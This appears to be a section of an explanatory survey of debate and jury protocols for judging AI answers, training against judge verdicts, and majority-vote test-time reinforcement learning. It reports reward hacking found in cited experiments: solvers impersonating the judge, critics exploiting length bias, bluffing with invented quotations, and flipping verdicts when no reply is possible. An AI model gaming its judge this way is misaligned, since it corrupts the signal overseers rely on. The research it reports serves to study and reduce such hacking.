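Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical case in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that several judges might compensate for one another's exploitable weaknesses. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury may reduce this risk.

The benefit of using several jurors, like that of votes among models, depends on whether they make the same errors. Suppose that each of three jurors would misjudge a fifth of the claims that could decide a debate. If they all misjudge the same fifth, a majority vote will too. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong on 10.4% of claims, and with seven jurors a majority will be wrong on 3.3%. If no two of the three jurors misjudge the same claim, the majority will always be right.

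A debater that can steer the debate only needs to find one claim that the jury gets wrong. A diverse jury gets fewer claims wrong, so finding one is harder but still possible.

When most judges share an error, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single judge. In one of the detective stories, about a missing briefcase, only 29% of judges identified the culprit. If we drew three jurors at random from people like these, their majority would be right only 20% of the time, and with seven jurors, only 11%.

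Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel. For the votes, they later combined verdicts that people had given individually after the same debate into 72 groups of three. Many of these people had also gone on to discuss the question with one to three other people or with two models that argued for opposite answers. In the next table, the vote rows show how often the group's answer was right, and the discussion rows show how often individuals were right.

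| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People in discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person and two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Debate raised the accuracy of the majority votes by 19.4 points, and that of the same people individually by 13 points. Much of the extra gain is arithmetic, since voting lowers accuracy when most people are wrong and raises it when most are right. Across all 324 people who gave an individual verdict on the question debated, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A majority of three independent people like these would be right 48% of the time before the debate and 63% after it, close to the 62.5% accuracy of the actual votes after debate.

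Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest score, but only two more groups out of 72 got the right answer. Weighting works when confident people are more often right. In this study, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so giving them extra weight would not have helped.

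Discussion between judges had no measurable benefit for people and could make models less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two held one general belief and the third held the opposite. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave way more than half the time, while those in the majority changed their answer 5% of the time. When no consensus was required, minority judges with a true belief gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while those with a false belief adopted it in 17.7%. Increasing the number of copies from three to seven did not significantly improve any kind of panel.

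Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, while it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. This supports the argument for diversity, but the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may have come from the personas rather than the mix of models.

The jury argument mainly concerns an opponent who looks for errors that the jurors share, and no panel in this study faced one. The debaters defended statements the researchers had fixed in advance and did not know what the judges believed. The researchers also did not test a simple vote among different models. Among human jurors, a vote had worked at least as well as discussion and had taken less of their time.

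## What happens when a model is trained to win the judge's approval?

Most of the experiments so far tested judges on answers and arguments from models that had not learned from those judges' verdicts. Training a model on a judge's verdicts makes high-scoring answers more common, so the model is likely to learn to exploit any weakness the judge has.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, but accepts nearly any answer that contains the phrase "as is well known". If only one answer in a thousand contains the phrase, the judge's balanced accuracy on a test will be about 90%, and nobody will notice the problem. But the phrase almost guarantees a reward, so a model in training will use it more and more, whether its answers are right or wrong. Once every answer contains it, the same unchanged judge will accept nearly everything, and its balanced accuracy will be close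 to 50%.

A model trained to win a judge's approval can learn to raise its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for mathematical solutions that a judge model approved, and the model began adding comments in which it impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

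Reward hacking does not appear in every experiment. A post on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examines a well-known paper on models that learned to mislead people. When the researchers repeated one of the paper's simulated experiments in a more realistic set-up, the reward hacking disappeared and training raised accuracy to over 70%, though they tried only one setting.

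### Trained debaters and trained consultants

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained one copy of Llama 3 8B as a debater and another as a consultant, using the QuALITY stories, which the judge could not read. Each model wrote two versions of each speech, and training made it more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The debater practised against copies of itself. The researchers had first trained the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. They left the judge unchanged after that.

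Both models became more convincing with training. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultant went from persuading the judge 36% of the time to about half the time. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points in debates but showed no clear trend in consultancy.

By the end of training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultant seemed to quote less, though the trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to an ordinary GPT-4o judge. The correlation between win rates with this judge and with the training judge was 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants, so the consultant had apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on the training judge.

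The researchers assigned the model's answers in this experiment, so training could teach it to argue better but not to choose better answers. A developer who wants a useful model needs to know whether training improves the answers the model chooses itself.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues measured this at Google DeepMind in August 2026. They trained the solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on problems like those in the AIME competition.

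The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On its own, it solved about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The solver started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it. The judge then read both and decided whether the final answer was right. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They accept that the critic may sometimes lie, because its purpose is to make the reward more accurate.

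The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver received 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game, in which the critic can gain only what the solver loses.

The reward therefore combines debate with repeated sampling, which makes the reward steadier. Suppose the judge accepts a certain wrong answer 75% of the time. A single verdict gives a reward of 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Averaging eight verdicts reduces the standard deviation to 0.15, but the expected reward for the wrong answer is still 0.75. A critique can lower it only by making the judge accept the answer less often.

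| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% | Fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval alone and training on true answers. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily during training without a critic, but remained stable for much longer with one.

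The results after the peak matter more than the 2-point difference at the peak. The researchers could locate each peak because they had the right answers. A developer without those answers would not know when to stop, and a solver trained without a critic gets worse if training continues past the peak. The published 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak is also overconfident, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. It rests on three training runs without a critic and four with one.

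Debate training was slower. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems.

Two remedies that didn't use a critic both did worse than the plain judge. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

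Hacking may spread so easily partly because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from problem to problem. When the researchers trained solvers on only a fifth of the problems, the one rewarded for true answers lost much of its advantage on new problems, while the one rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward. A trick that fools the judge about algebra probably works for geometry too, but a solver has to learn the mathematics of each separately.

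Rewards also overrode instructions in an experiment where the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver obeyed at first, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it went back to solving problems correctly and reached a similar peak accuracy. This is a mild test, because a model that follows a bad prompt may be much easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

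### Why the critiques had to be short

The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. Since the solver lost almost regardless of what it wrote, training gave it little reward for correct answers.

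The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the critic's reward for going over the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

Even short critiques were sometimes unfair. Some pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem or declared in capital letters that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. One version of the prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because agreeing with the solver reduced its reward.

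Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to going second. The solver must write a solution that survives any attack, while the critic can fit its attack to that solution. They also worry that a word limit may exclude sound objections. In the clinical trial example, 150 words are plenty to quote the sentence about the high-dose group, but explaining a subtle error in a long proof may take more.

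The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and often got away with it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, letting the solver reply didn't help, much as rebuttals had added little in tests without training.

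A critic that can identify correct solutions may still struggle to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the right answers to train the critic on solutions from a fixed model, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change.

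### When the solver improves and the judge gets worse

Another group ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found more hacking by the critic. They trained Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on true answers.

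Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a longer format with two critiques, the critic would first agree that the solution looked correct, then call it incorrect in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 25% and 5%. Its balanced accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, but it still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so training still favours right answers. Arcadia Alignment also points out that the reward only has to be informative on average.

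Several differences in set-up could explain why the critic did more damage here:

- **Difficulty.** Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen had nearly mastered its problems before training. They think this led the other group to weaken it artificially, by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.
- **Length.** The critic could also write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times as much as the DeepMind critics.
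- **The judge.** Llama 3.1 8B is a weak judge. When Qwen itself judged, the same hacking developed more slowly and was less extreme, but that judge was almost perfect at the start and had little need of a critic.
- **The baseline.** Without a critic, the Qwen solver's accuracy rose instead of peaking and falling, so there was no decline for a critic to prevent.

Nobody has varied these one at a time, and the Qwen results come from a single random seed. The results of the two experiments also differ less than their conclusions suggest, because the DeepMind critics took over the debate too when they had no length limit.

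### Does the critic need training as well?

The case for debate depends on the opponent getting better at finding errors as the solver gets better at hiding them. Arcadia Alignment tested whether this matters by imitating training without changing any model. The researchers imitated training the solver by picking the highest-rated of 50 answers, and training the critic by collecting 50 critiques of each answer and picking the most damaging one.

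On programming problems, choosing answers by the judge's rating alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead made almost no further difference, on these problems or on the other two kinds of task. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's ratings over them, and little from choosing the harshest.

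Stronger critiques did help on some individual questions, usually by giving an example on which a program failed. One program calculated how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. In the simplest disputed case, the network is three points in a row and the walk starts in the middle. The program's answer was 6. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

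The true answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, and each attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The critique that won the judge's approval was right that the program failed, but its own calculation was also wrong.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train both roles together. In their preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn were no better than no critic. The difference in method may explain the disagreement. Selecting among 50 answers can only find tricks the model already uses occasionally, whereas training can develop a new trick over many problems, including one that a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment says that its method cannot capture this, and that its samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

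### When the majority answer is the reward

A developer can also train a model without a judge, by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. *TTRL* (2025) introduced this as test-time reinforcement learning. The method treats the majority answer as the label and rewards every sample that matches it. It doesn't need known correct answers, so the model can train on the same questions it has to solve.

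If the majority is wrong, training reinforces the error. Suppose six of ten samples say that the drug in the clinical trial helped all 240 patients, and four correctly say that it helped only the high-dose group. Only the six earn a reward. In the next round, perhaps eight samples give the wrong answer, which makes the majority answer look more certain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

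The method therefore works best where the model is already fairly good. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 60.4% to 83.6% on one task but left it at 0.8% on another.

Average accuracy can hide a lot of damage. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. The table shows their results on MATH-500.

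| Model | Accuracy before and after | Problems newly learned | Problems that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.9% → 52.1% | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% → 81.0% | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% → 89.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Overall accuracy can rise even as the model does worse on many problems, because training, like voting, amplifies the model's existing tendencies. A majority vote can bring the same kind of gain without training.

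Some of the improvement does go beyond this. In *Mirage or Method?*, the accuracy of the majority vote itself kept rising on tasks where training helped. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model occasionally solved problems on which its first majority vote had been wrong.

As with ordinary voting, extra samples cannot correct a wrong majority. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, majority-vote training collapsed in 3 of 30 combinations of model and test. Training that rewarded the model for confidence collapsed in 11. Some runs that did not count as collapses also went badly. In one, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of mathematics questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

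Before a wrong answer takes over, the majority often switches back and forth between answers. Lin and colleagues found that 41.1% of Llama's samples on MATH-500 were right during this switching, but only 3.3% were right once the majority had settled on the wrong answer. The model rarely recovered on those problems. This training also makes the share of samples that agree a worse measure of confidence, because it rewards agreement directly.

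The researchers used the switching as a warning sign. Their method reduces the reward while the majority answer is unstable, gives some reward to common minority answers, and skips many updates on problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with others. For Llama, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. But the method cannot detect whether the dominant answer is right.

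*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that every method which rewards a model for its own confidence or agreement eventually collapses, however carefully developers tune it. These methods can still help a model make better use of what it knows, but further progress needs a reward from outside the model. For mathematics, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes giving more weight in the vote to answers that an external tool has verified. A summary would have to be checked against its source document.
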